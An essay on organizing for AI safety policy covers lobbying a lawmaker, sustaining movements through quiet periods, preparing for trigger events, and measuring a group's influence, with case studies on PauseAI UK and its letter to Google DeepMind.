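The clearest legislative success for people worried about AI has been defeating a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. State officials of both parties, child-safety groups, musicians and AI safety organizations such as Encode objected, and their supporters called their senators. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

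Supporters of the ban tried to put it into the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. An order can't repeal a state's law, but the campaigners now have to defend those laws in both Congress and the courts.

AI safety volunteers were a small part of this coalition, and they have less influence with a Republican senator than a Republican governor who objects to losing power does. They had the same advantages as the opponents of SOPA. They only needed to stop one clause, and their allies didn't have to agree about superintelligence. They were also protecting states' power to pass useful laws, such as California's SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored and the governor signed in September 2025. It requires the largest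 AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As with net neutrality, a state law may remain in force after a friendly majority in Washington is gone.

Lawmakers also have to think about money. Leading the Future opposes AI regulation and is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend as much as it likes on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target, chosen in November 2025, was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Other state legislators could see that the fund might spend against them too if they sponsored one.

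The safety side also has money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an organization that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That may reassure a lawmaker who fears attack ads. It may also make her suspect that volunteers who visit her office are working for one AI company against another, so they should be ready to say who funds their group.

### One lawmaker, from choice to answer

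A British chapter might cover five constituencies. One MP already supports a pause, and another has called the subject science fiction. A third is a minister, who can't publicly oppose government policy. The fourth belongs to a small party and has little influence. The fifth is a governing-party backbencher who sits on the committee that examines technology. She has never spoken about AI, and she won her seat by 1,800 votes. The chapter should start with her, because she hasn't made up her mind and ministers have some reason to listen to her.

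Seventy people on the chapter's mailing list live in the MP's constituency. At the rate People's Vote achieved, an email asking them to write to her would produce two or three letters. The volunteers phone all 70 instead, which takes about a day between them. They ask for letters in people's own words and look for four people to visit her at one of her regular sessions for constituents. She might think only programmers cared if all four were programmers, so the volunteers choose a family doctor, a head teacher, a retired police officer and the owner of an accounting firm who uses AI every day.

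The appointment will last perhaps fifteen minutes, so the four rehearse. The doctor thanks the MP for her help with a local clinic. Each of the others takes a minute to explain why they came, and the accountant asks her to add her name to an amendment that lets a regulator inspect the most powerful AI systems before companies release them. If she won't, they have an easier request ready, which is to send the minister a written question asking whether the government already has the power to do this. They leave one page with a local example and one reliable source.

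They also tell her that their group wants an international pause. She will find out from its name anyway, and she may feel tricked if she hears it first from a colleague. When she asks a question none of them can answer, the head teacher says so and promises a reply within two days, which gives them a reason to write again.

That evening the doctor emails to thank her and repeats exactly what she said she would do. A week later he phones the aide who sat in on the meeting. If the deadline for signing the amendment is the 20th, he asks for an answer by the 15th. If she signs, the chapter thanks her in the local newspaper, since she took a risk and deserves to gain something from it. Either way, two of the four go back in a couple of months with two people she hasn't met.

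Suppose the MP replies that AI safety is a very important issue, that the government takes it seriously, and that she will bear the volunteers' views in mind. The letter contains no decision or date and doesn't mention the amendment, though a new volunteer may report it to the chapter as a success. A reply by itself means little, because British MPs answer most of their mail. In one experiment they replied to 91% of emails. The volunteers can send the letter to other chapters to see whether other MPs from her party are using the same paragraphs.

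A lawmaker who is interested but stuck usually gives details. She might say that her party managers have told her not to sign, but that she will raise the matter with the minister on Thursday, and the chapter can check on Friday whether she did. If her answer stays vague, the doctor should write once more to ask whether she has decided against the amendment, and why. A plain refusal is more useful than another warm letter, because she may name an objection the volunteers can answer or a person whose support would change her mind.

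They should treat a third vague reply as a no. They can bring more people, perhaps including a local employer she knows, or spend the next few months on a different MP and return to her when an election or an AI accident gives her a reason to reconsider. Whoever keeps the chapter's records should write down what she said and when, since the volunteer who visits her next year may never have met the doctor.

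## Lasting through defeats and falling attention

Public attention to almost any cause fades, often long before anyone solves the problem. Volunteers who return to the same lawmaker every few months will sometimes find that nobody else is talking to her about AI. A group that wants to last has to get through the years of low attention and be ready when attention returns.

### Why attention rises and falls

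In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and a few interested groups worry about a problem. Then something dramatic alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can fix the problem. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then fades because some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about a frightening subject, and many get bored. After that the problem gets only short bursts of attention, although the agencies and laws created at the peak still have some effect.

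Downs thought this cycle happens to problems that don't hurt most people in daily life, that come from something many people benefit from, and that stop being exciting news. The risk of extinction from AI meets the first two conditions. It meets the third less well, because companies keep releasing more powerful systems, and any of them could make the risk news again. AI groups may therefore face several short cycles instead of one long one. Downs illustrated his idea with examples such as pollution but didn't test it systematically, so groups can't use it to predict how long a quiet period will last.

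AI groups are least prepared for his third stage. A pause sounds attractive until an opponent says what people would lose, such as jobs, investment or new medicines. Volunteers who have learned only to explain the danger will have little to say in reply.

### Keeping a movement alive in quiet years

In *Social Movement Continuity* (1989), the sociologist Verta Taylor studied American campaigners for women's rights between the movement's peaks, from 1945 to the mid-1960s. She found that a small movement had survived these years, though most historians thought there was none. It was in what she called abeyance, a holding pattern that let it keep its aims, skills and friendships in a hostile period.

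Her main example was the National Woman's Party, which had fought for the vote and then spent decades campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment. It had lost most of its members, but those who remained were deeply committed and had often known one another for years. Some lived together at its Washington headquarters. A few leaders made the decisions. In 1964 party members helped get a ban on sex discrimination into the Civil Rights Act, and the larger women's movement that formed soon afterward took up their amendment.

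The same closeness made it hard for the party to grow. Its members were mostly white, well-off and aging, and they had little contact with Black women or younger activists. An AI group that shrinks to ten old friends could have the same trouble, because newcomers will notice that everyone else shares a history they weren't part of. Taylor also studied a group that survived. Many others presumably closed without leaving records to study, and new movements sometimes start without any help from survivors.

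Ten people can still do useful work in a quiet year. They can meet every month, visit the same two lawmakers twice, keep the mailing list and bank account in order, and hold one public talk each season so that new people have a way to join.

### Four movements after their peaks

Four European movements declined, with different outcomes. Organizers supplied most of the turnout figures below, including all of the German climate figures.

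| Movement | High points | Low point | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain | At least 60,000 at the end of its Easter march, 1960; about 100,000 members in the mid-1980s | About 2,000 members in the early 1970s | Still campaigning; Britain still has nuclear weapons |
| Movement against nuclear power, Germany | 28,000 at Wyhl, 1975; about 100,000 in Hanover, 1979; about 250,000 nationwide, March 2011 | No membership figures; much smaller protests between waves | Last three reactors closed April 15, 2023 |
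| Fridays for Future, Germany | 1.4 million, September 2019 | 75,000, September 2024 | Local groups continue |
| Just Stop Oil, Britain | Small groups of people willing to go to jail; about 3,300 arrests by its own count | None; it stopped while still active | Ended street action in spring 2025 |

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in 1958 and wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, whatever other countries did. Each Easter its supporters marched between London and the weapons research center at Aldermaston. In October 1960 the Labour Party's conference backed CND's policy, but the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, got the vote reversed a year later. By then the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others had set up a separate group for mass civil disobedience, which divided the campaign. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere made the danger feel less urgent,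 and many young marchers moved on to opposing the Vietnam War.

CND kept a small office and had loyal supporters in the churches and the Labour Party. It had about 4,000 members when NATO decided in December 1979 to put American cruise missiles in Britain and other countries. Five years later it had about 100,000. Many people formed their own local groups first and joined CND later, so the members who had kept CND going didn't create this revival. But CND gave the newcomers a name they knew and an organization to join. The missiles still arrived in November 1983, five months after Labour lost an election in which it had promised to remove Britain's nuclear weapons. They left under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

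The German movement had stronger local roots. In February 1975, farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border. The police cleared them out, but days later about 28,000 people came and took the site back. They held it for months and ran an adult education program in the woods. A court halted construction that March, and the company never built the plant.

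Several institutions grew out of these fights. In 1977 people from the movement helped found the Öko-Institut, a research institute whose scientists could challenge the industry's experts. The Green Party, formed in 1980, entered the national parliament in 1983 with 5.6% of the vote. Germany's proportional representation made that possible, and a party with the same support in Britain or the United States would probably have won no seats. At Gorleben, where the government wanted to store nuclear waste, local farmers repeatedly blocked waste shipments from the 1990s until 2011, which gave volunteers a regular reason to meet.

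In 1998 the Greens joined a German national government that passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government delayed the phase-out in 2010. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans marched, and the Greens won control of a state that conservatives had governed for almost 60 years. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close every reactor. Britain and France kept nuclear power after the same accident. It mattered more in Germany because the country already had a phase-out plan to return to, a party that would benefit and a public that had argued about reactors for 36 years.

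A durable movement can still pursue the wrong goal. Germany burned more coal as its reactors closed, and in a 2019 paper Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

Fridays for Future grew much faster. It began with Greta Thunberg sitting outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and 13 months later organizers counted more than 7 million people worldwide in a week of protests. In March 2020 the pandemic closed the schools, so students could not gather or strike from lessons. They moved online and drew far less attention. In September 2021, when the German branch could march again before an election, it counted 620,000 people. It counted fewer each September for the next three years.

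The pandemic explains only part of this decline. War and inflation drew news coverage away from climate, and Thunberg's statements about Gaza in late 2023 divided the movement. School students also grow up, so a 15-year-old who marched in 2019 was 20 by 2024 and had probably left home. Campus AI groups will lose their leaders on a similar schedule. But the activists won something lasting in April 2021, when young plaintiffs, with help from established environmental organizations, persuaded Germany's constitutional court that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts to the future. The government then moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

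Just Stop Oil began in 2022 with one demand, that Britain stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Labour promised to issue no new licenses to explore new fields and won the election of July 2024. The following March, the group announced that it had won and would give up disruptive protest, and it held its last demonstration in London a month later. Labour's leaders had condemned the group and never credited it with the policy. Long prison sentences and new police powers had also made each action much riskier, so declaring victory was a convenient way to stop. It was probably a good decision too. A group that stops after a partial win spares its volunteers a slow decline, but somebody else then needs to watch whether the government keeps its promise.

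### Trigger events

Fukushima was a trigger event, a term that Mark and Paul Engler take from Bill Moyer. In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), the brothers, a journalist and an organizer, describe how such events can start a "moment of the whirlwind", when far more people suddenly want to act than any group could have recruited. Organizers have to drop their usual plans, and officials consider things they ruled out a month earlier. Campaigners can also create these moments, as Gandhi did with his 1930 march to the sea to make salt.

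The Englers think most groups waste these moments because they have no way to integrate new people. A newcomer arrives angry and hopeful, finds no task and nobody who knows her name, and doesn't return once news coverage fades. Occupy Wall Street spread from one New York park to hundreds of cities in the fall of 2011, but within about two months the police cleared the park, and many of the people who gathered there had no other meeting to go to. By contrast, the Serbian student group Otpor, which helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, trained newcomers in about a week and had them plan an action of their own.

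The Engler brothers chose their cases knowing how each had turned out, and Paul Engler helped found an organization that trains activists in this approach. But their explanation fits research on recruitment, which has found that people need somebody to invite them and a specific thing to do.

British AI campaigners had their first sudden surge of attention after Jacob Coxon made his accusations against the AI companies on September 8, 2026. Four days later, more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Parliament soon invited Coxon to give evidence, according to Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026). ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers for almost two years by then, which may help explain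 why so many were ready to act within days.

PauseAI UK called an emergency protest outside Downing Street about a week after the resignation. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, dates the protest to Tuesday, September 15, and IBTimes UK dates it to the following day. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told Foot that he and one other person were the only people at its first protest, in 2023. Now tens of thousands had signed up to the campaign within days. On September 15, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government should "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries.

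Most of the people at PauseAI's November 21 march were young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far, Mills reported. But even if "tens of thousands" of sign-ups meant only 20,000, the crowd of about 1,000 equaled 5% of them, and some of the marchers had surely joined before September. Nobody seems to have published how many of the newcomers came to a second event, which would better show whether the group kept them.

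The political gains were also limited. According to CiudadCCS, the House of Commons Library noted in mid-October that Britain still had no law specifically on AI. Writing a law takes months, far longer than it takes a minister to express concern, and by then public interest may be declining, which is the fourth stage of Downs's cycle.

A researcher's warning is an unusual trigger because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Skeptics can call it marketing, since saying that a company's product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful. Miller said he understood why people suspected a stunt and answered that many leading scientists share the concern. Volunteers at a street stall need a similar answer. An accident would be easier to explain, but the group would have to speak carefully about the people who had been hurt.

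### What to have ready

A group can't know when the next trigger event will come, but it can prepare for the first week afterward by setting up a sign-up page in advance. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* is a good model. People enter their postcode, so that organizers can put them in touch with a local group, and choose how they want to help, with options such as outreach, fundraising, art and running a university event. A separate box lets them agree to hear from the group after the march. A sign-up page could also give the date of the next meeting, so that people can plan to attend as soon as they sign up.

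A group can phone every newcomer when 200 people join, but not when 20,000 do. At twenty minutes each, those calls would take about 167 people a week of full-time work. A large group needs an online welcome meeting within two or three days, followed by local meetings the same week. If 1,000 of the 20,000 came to the online meeting and each host took a room of 20, the group would need 50 hosts. PauseAI UK has too few behind-the-scenes volunteers to provide that many, but many of the people who reliably come to its events could learn to host in an evening or two.

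The host's job is simple enough to practice. She asks everyone why they came, gives each person one task to finish that week, such as writing to their member of parliament, and tells them when and where the people near them will meet. The group should keep a list of free rooms and have a venue for each large town. Pull The Plug let groups of friends who lived far from the capital book a bus to its December march and pay what they could.

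Organizers should also agree in advance on which events would justify an emergency protest, who can call one and what it will demand. In England, organizers must normally give the police six days' notice of a march but not of a stationary protest, so a quick protest is usually a stationary one outside a building. The group's first statement should claim only what reporters have confirmed, because early accounts of accidents are often wrong and the group could blame the wrong company and have to apologize.

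### Whether slow organizing pays if time is short

Volunteer teams take months to build, but the people who most want a pause often think there are only a year or two left. Humans in Control's plan runs until early 2029. For now, the group is mostly finding volunteers and forming teams, especially in states that vote early in the presidential primaries. As the campaigns develop, those volunteers will ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. The group thinks that candidates are easier to influence while still working out their positions, and that a new president will have wide power over federal agencies and international negotiations.

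Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects that to be too late. He thinks that without a slowdown there is about an even chance of superintelligence by early 2028, when the first states will be voting and the next president will still be a year from taking office. He relies heavily on a November 2026 report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, on how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. In many of the futures he fears, only a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe. So he tells people without technical skills to press the companies directly or to lobby California's government. He would add Congress and the White House if there were an incident about ten times as serious as the recent Hugging Face cyberattack.

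His advice follows from his forecast, but the forecast is one person's reading of fairly new evidence. Even someone who accepts it still gives later dates about a 50% chance. Suppose an organizer thinks there is a 40% chance that the important decisions about AI will still be open in early 2029. To be worth as much as a plan that works immediately, a plan that works only then would have to do 2.5 times as much good if the decisions are still open. At 80%, it would have to do only 1.25 times as much. That is difficult for a slow plan but possible, since a president can do far more about an international treaty than a city council can.

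The fast options also need some of what slow organizing builds. A California legislator deciding whether to risk a fight with the state's richest companies will want to know whether her voters care. Congress might act within weeks of a terrible incident, and volunteers who already know their representative's staff would be much more useful then than strangers. Teams that are past the planning stage by the summer of 2027 could help in both situations.

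Gates's call for money within weeks is consistent with a plan for 2029, because slow work needs money early. If a donor gives in January 2027, a group might hire an organizer by March and have trained local leaders by September, a few months before the first primaries. If the same donor waits until July, those leaders won't be ready until about March 2028, after several states have voted. Donors should still ask what their money will pay for and by what date, because almost every fundraiser says the present moment is unusually urgent.

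Another response to short timelines is to do without most formal organization. In November 2026 the researcher Katja Grace proposed a network called Firebell, whose members would endorse a short statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it. She suggests dinners, talks with relatives, and bells rung across a city at eight every evening (Grace 2026, *Memo*). Anyone could join in a minute, and a single statement would be easier to keep from drifting than a long program. But a network that mainly asks its members to find more members gives lawmakers nothing specific to do, and people may tire of ringing bells. Firebell would be more useful if it passed the names of willing members to a nearby chapter.

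Some choices make sense whether the decisive years are 2027 and 2028 or the mid-2030s. A group can train leaders by having them run real events within a few weeks, as Humans in Control did with its November day of action, so that the training produces something even if there is no second year. It can also ask the current government for the safeguards it will want from the next one. Candidates will take a demand more seriously if other politicians have already had to answer it. Humans in Control says it also supports efforts to get safeguards from the current administration and Congress.

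Warning lawmakers in writing before an accident happens is also worthwhile on both timelines. Wiblin points out that politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about and did nothing to prevent. A dated letter that names a missing safeguard takes a volunteer an hour. It gives the lawmaker a reason to act quickly if an accident happens next spring, and it still starts a relationship if nothing happens for five years.

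Other choices depend on one forecast of how much time is left. Spending all of a group's savings on a single march, or encouraging students to leave university, makes sense only if there is almost no time, while spending two years building chapters before asking any politician for anything requires plenty of it. A group that is unsure can keep enough money to pay for a mailing list, a few rooms and one organizer for six months, and spend the rest on work that should show results within the year. It can then review its forecast every six months, preferably with someone who disagrees with it.

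## Judging whether the work is succeeding

Organizers tend to remember their busiest weeks and friendliest lawmakers, and they have often told donors that things are going well. A group can guard against this bias by deciding what it will measure, and what it would consider failure, before it knows the results.

### Activity, capacity and influence

Activity is what a group does and how many people it reaches. Capacity is what it could do next month because people have stayed and learned to lead. Influence is what lawmakers and companies do differently because the group exists.

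PauseAI had some activity, capacity and influence to assess in early 2026. Its first campaign across several countries produced thousands of emails to representatives, which is activity. Within weeks of its training conference in Brussels, participants had founded a Belgian chapter, which adds capacity if the chapter lasts. Influence was harder to establish. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, spoke at the conference about extending the code of practice that accompanies the Act. PauseAI reported that he had suggested conditional restrictions on developing AI beyond certain levels of capability, while PauseAI UK reported that he thought the code could cover systems that companies use internally. He may have said both, but the proposals are quite different, so it is worth writing down a lawmaker's exact words the same day.

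Activity is the easiest thing to count but the least informative measure of success. The monthly counts a group keeps to check its recruiting are enough to track it.

To judge its capacity, Humans in Control asks whether volunteers stay, take on meaningful responsibility, and build teams that continue without close staff direction. A group can measure the first by recording how many of each month's newcomers are still active after three and six months. If half of them leave after the first month and a tenth of those remaining leave each month after that, about 40% will remain at three months and 30% at six. For the other two, it can count the people who have finished a job that others depended on, and the teams that met three times in a quarter without staff arranging the meetings.

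PauseAI UK could start by tracking its 20 or so regular behind-the-scenes volunteers and the 100 or so people who reliably turn up when asked. If 14 of the 20 are still active six months later, the retention rate is 70%, but in a group this small, luck alone could easily move that figure 20 points in either direction. It is more useful to ask why each of the other six left.

A group can measure its influence by what lawmakers do on the record and how much they risk by doing it. A friendly statement carries almost no risk, an amendment ties a lawmaker's name to a specific text, and a vote against her own party can damage her career. A new rule also has to take effect before it counts as a success. Pi and colleagues describe a dispute in Idaho over a secret formula that set people's Medicaid budgets. The people affected won a replacement in 2017, but the state still hadn't fully put it in place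 by 2026.

### Trazzi's questions to PauseAI UK

In the spring of 2026, PauseAI UK published an account of its achievements and asked for money. Michaël Trazzi, who had made the film about SB 1047 that the group showed in Parliament, replied in public with a list of questions. He began by calling the group's director, Joseph Miller, one of the most competent people in the field, and said the group should keep getting funding.

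PauseAI UK had written that its work on the parliamentary debate put it in a strong position with MPs. Trazzi then asked how it knew, how many MPs had used its notes, and how many had come to the film, adding that he remembered one or two. He also asked how many dedicated volunteers the group had, since one of its plans required 10,000.

Miller named the three MPs he believed had used the notes, admitted that the screening was "quite small", and gave the figures of 20 and 100. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20% with the group's current staff and funding, and 50% with ten staff. But he also redefined a dedicated volunteer as someone who gives five hours a month, including time at events, so some of the 100 might now count as well as the 20. If the number doubled every seven months, it would take a little over five years to reach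 10,000 from 20 and just under four from 100, so the looser definition could bring the goal more than a year closer without anyone doing more work.

This is a good model for reviewing a group's claims. Trazzi knew the work well, wanted it to succeed, and didn't depend on PauseAI UK for a salary. Miller conceded some points and defended others, such as the chance that a government would respond to an AI accident. A less sympathetic reviewer might also have asked whether the three MPs would have said much the same without the notes.

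### Doubling every seven months

PauseAI UK also reported that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. When Trazzi questioned this, Miller said he hadn't meant people to take the exact number seriously, and that his main point was that growth was accelerating. Attendance at the November march makes it possible to check the trend.

If a crowd grows from N₀ to N₁ in t months, its doubling time is t / log₂(N₁/N₀). The marches of February 28 and November 21 were almost nine months apart. Mills and CiudadCCS both put the November crowd at about 1,000, though both may have got the number from PauseAI. The doubling time depends mostly on which figure one uses for the February crowd.

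| February crowd | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | A million marchers at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Half of PauseAI UK's count, because Pull the Plug co-organized the march | About 3 months | Mid-2029 |
| 300 | PauseAI UK's count | About 5 months | Early 2031 |
| 500 | Pull the Plug's count | About 9 months | Early 2034 |

If the count doubles every seven months, growing from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, or nearly six years. The doubling time also depends on the November count. If the "hundreds" in one news report meant 500, then a starting count of 300 would give a doubling time of about a year, and a starting count of 500 would mean there had been no growth.

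A calculation like this is useful for testing a forecast. Doubling every seven months from 300 predicts about 700 people in November, and PauseAI UK had said in the spring that it wanted its next march to be at least twice the size of February's. By the group's own count, the November march beat both numbers. The calculation also shows that steady growth is unlikely to produce a million marchers before 2030, so anyone who expects superintelligence by then and is relying on a march that size is relying on a trigger event.

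But an exponential curve can be drawn through any two counts if the second is larger. Jacob Coxon's accusations brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups in September, so turnout may have jumped once rather than grown steadily. Turnout also depends on how hard the organizers work, as Miller said about his small protest in February 2025. And growth has to slow as a group runs out of worried people to recruit.

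The next march will be more informative, especially if it takes place in a quiet month. If attendance doubled every seven months, about 1,800 people would march in May 2027. If 600 come, September's increase was probably a one-time jump.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's best-known claim to influence is its campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model that Google released without a safety report on March 25, 2025. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to explain how governments were involved in testing its models, if they were. The first report came three weeks later and didn't mention outside testers, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. In June, PauseAI protested outside the company's London office. Its volunteers also emailed their MPs, asking them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the group published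 on August 29.

Of the letter's 63 signatories, 14 were MPs and 22 sat in the House of Lords. The other 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so they couldn't vote on a British AI bill. The list was still impressive for a group with so few regular volunteers.

Google told Fortune that it was keeping its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The wording left it some discretion, because companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". A Google executive had also called the release experimental, but TIME pointed out that the company had already given the model to all its free users.

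The letter had one fairly clear result. In April, Google didn't answer reporters who asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, had been involved. When TIME asked while reporting on the letter, Google said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public. It also named three outside testers. The letter had asked for this kind of disclosure.

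In November, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced Google's next major model and said the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". PauseAI UK mentions this alongside the letter in its list of achievements, without quite claiming that the letter led to the early access.

The letter asked Google to treat any publicly available model as deployed, to set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and say when they did their work. It didn't ask for early government access. Google did better on some of this with Gemini 3. It published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the same month it released the model, even though it called the model a preview. The announcement named several outside testers but didn't say when they did their work. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi welcomed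 how quickly the safety results came out but complained that the results didn't name the testers.

Google had other reasons to give the institute early access. It may have been returning to its usual practice, since Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing since November 2023. Its competitors were also giving the institute early access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the institute among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google also signed the EU's code of practice that summer, which the same document summarizes. The code requires companies to have independent evaluators assess their models, with some exceptions, but they don't have to use the British institute.

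British officials may have asked privately. In July 2025, before the letter, a minister told Parliament that the institute was discussing safety with Google DeepMind and other developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The minister was answering a question about Gemini 2.5 Pro that an MP had submitted two days after PauseAI's protest, so even those discussions may not have been entirely separate from the campaign.

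| Possible reason for early access | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The letter and its press coverage | Google staff or documents that date the decision to after August 29 and mention the criticism |
| A return to usual practice | Proof that the institute tested earlier Gemini models before release |
| Competition | Google staff comparing their testing with OpenAI's or Anthropic's before the decision |
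| The EU code | Similar changes that autumn at other companies that signed, but not at those that refused |
| Private pressure from officials | Records of meetings before August 29 in which officials asked for access |

Some of this evidence may never become public. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the same early access from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister declined to give "a running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without that answer, outsiders can't tell whether Google changed on its own or along with the other companies.

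Suppose Google had an 80% chance of giving the institute early access without the letter, and the letter raised this to 90%. Then, given that Google did give early access, there is about a one in nine chance that the letter made the difference. These numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks Google had lost interest in the institute would give the letter more credit. PauseAI UK can safely say that its letter helped get Google to disclose when the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could strengthen the claim that the letter also led to early access by asking former Google and institute staff what they remember, and by checking whether Google gives early access to later models.

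### How often movements change policy

Research on other movements suggests how much influence to expect. In 2002 the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed a decade of articles in major journals and found that parties, interest groups and movement organizations affected policy no more than half the time. Edwin Amenta and three colleagues reviewed the field again in 2010 and concluded that most studies find the largest movements had some influence, but that researchers had not established how much movements matter in general.

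In *Useless Protest?* (2007), Marco Giugni studied American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995. These are the movements most similar to the AI groups, and he found little sign that their protests changed policy by themselves. Protest worked better when the movement also had political allies or favorable public opinion. The peace movement had the least effect, and its demands concerned foreign policy, as a demand for an AI treaty would.

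These studies probably make movements look more successful than they are, because researchers tend to choose campaigns they have heard of. If 10 of 100 campaigns succeed, and researchers write about eight of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, a reader will think that campaigns succeed almost half the time instead of one time in ten.

William Gamson tried to avoid this by drawing his 53 American groups at random from a long list he compiled from historical works. Twenty-six won new advantages, and 22 won neither new advantages nor acceptance. But his list left out groups that no historian had mentioned, and many of the winning groups wanted much less than an international treaty.

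One of the cases Pi and colleagues studied was a March 2023 open letter that called on AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The companies carried on, and the researchers put the letter among the cases with minimal or unresolved outcomes. It got wide publicity, but the harm hadn't happened yet and the demand threatened the industry's whole business. The researchers think campaigners in such cases may get further by first building up evidence and procedural safeguards. PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind did something like this by asking for disclosure rather than a halt.

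A group working for a pause should therefore expect to go years without winning its main demand, which makes it hard to tell a sound long campaign from one that isn't working. In the meantime, the group has to judge its work by smaller results.

### A one-page scorecard

The scorecard below is for a group about the size of PauseAI UK. No study supports the exact thresholds. They are starting points that a group should adjust before it begins counting and then keep fixed for a year.

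| What to count | Encouraging result | Result that should change the plan | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity:** people at their first event | Rises along with new contacts | Contacts rise for six months but first-timers don't | Send fewer mass messages and make more calls |
| **Capacity:** newcomers active after three months | About 40% | Under 25% two quarters in a row | Stop recruitment drives until the first month goes better |
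| Newcomers active after six months | About 30% | Under 15% two quarters in a row | Interview people who left and reduce workloads |
| People giving over three hours a month behind the scenes | Grows from 20 to 40 in a year | Still about 20, mostly the same people | Move staff time from events to coaching |
| Teams that run without staff | Three within a year | None six months after training | Coach fewer leaders and let them make more decisions |
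| **Influence:** lawmakers who take a recorded step the group asked for | Five new ones a year | A year of friendly statements only | Approach different lawmakers or ask for something smaller |
| Government or company practices | One change the group requested in writing, still in place a year later | None in two years | Choose a different target or first demand |
| **Harm:** threats by members, allies lost, support from only one party | None | Any threat, or a year with no new supporters from one side of politics | Deal with it before holding another event |

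A chapter of ten people could use four of these rows, with smaller numbers. It should record the counts next to any percentages and name whoever did the counting.

When AI drops out of the news, fewer people will come to a first event however good the organizers are. This can look like failure, so the group should compare itself with other chapters over the same months. Retention of existing members depends less on the news, and a sharp drop in it usually means something is wrong inside the group.

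Targets also tempt people to aim for whatever is easiest to count. An organizer who needs to meet five lawmakers by December will visit five who already agree. An outside reviewer, such as an organizer from another movement or a fair-minded critic, can guard against this by choosing three scorecard entries every six months and phoning the people involved.

A group that misses its capacity and influence targets at two reviews in a row, despite making real changes to its plan in between, should consider joining a stronger group nearby. Its volunteers could then keep working together without having to run an organization that isn't making progress.
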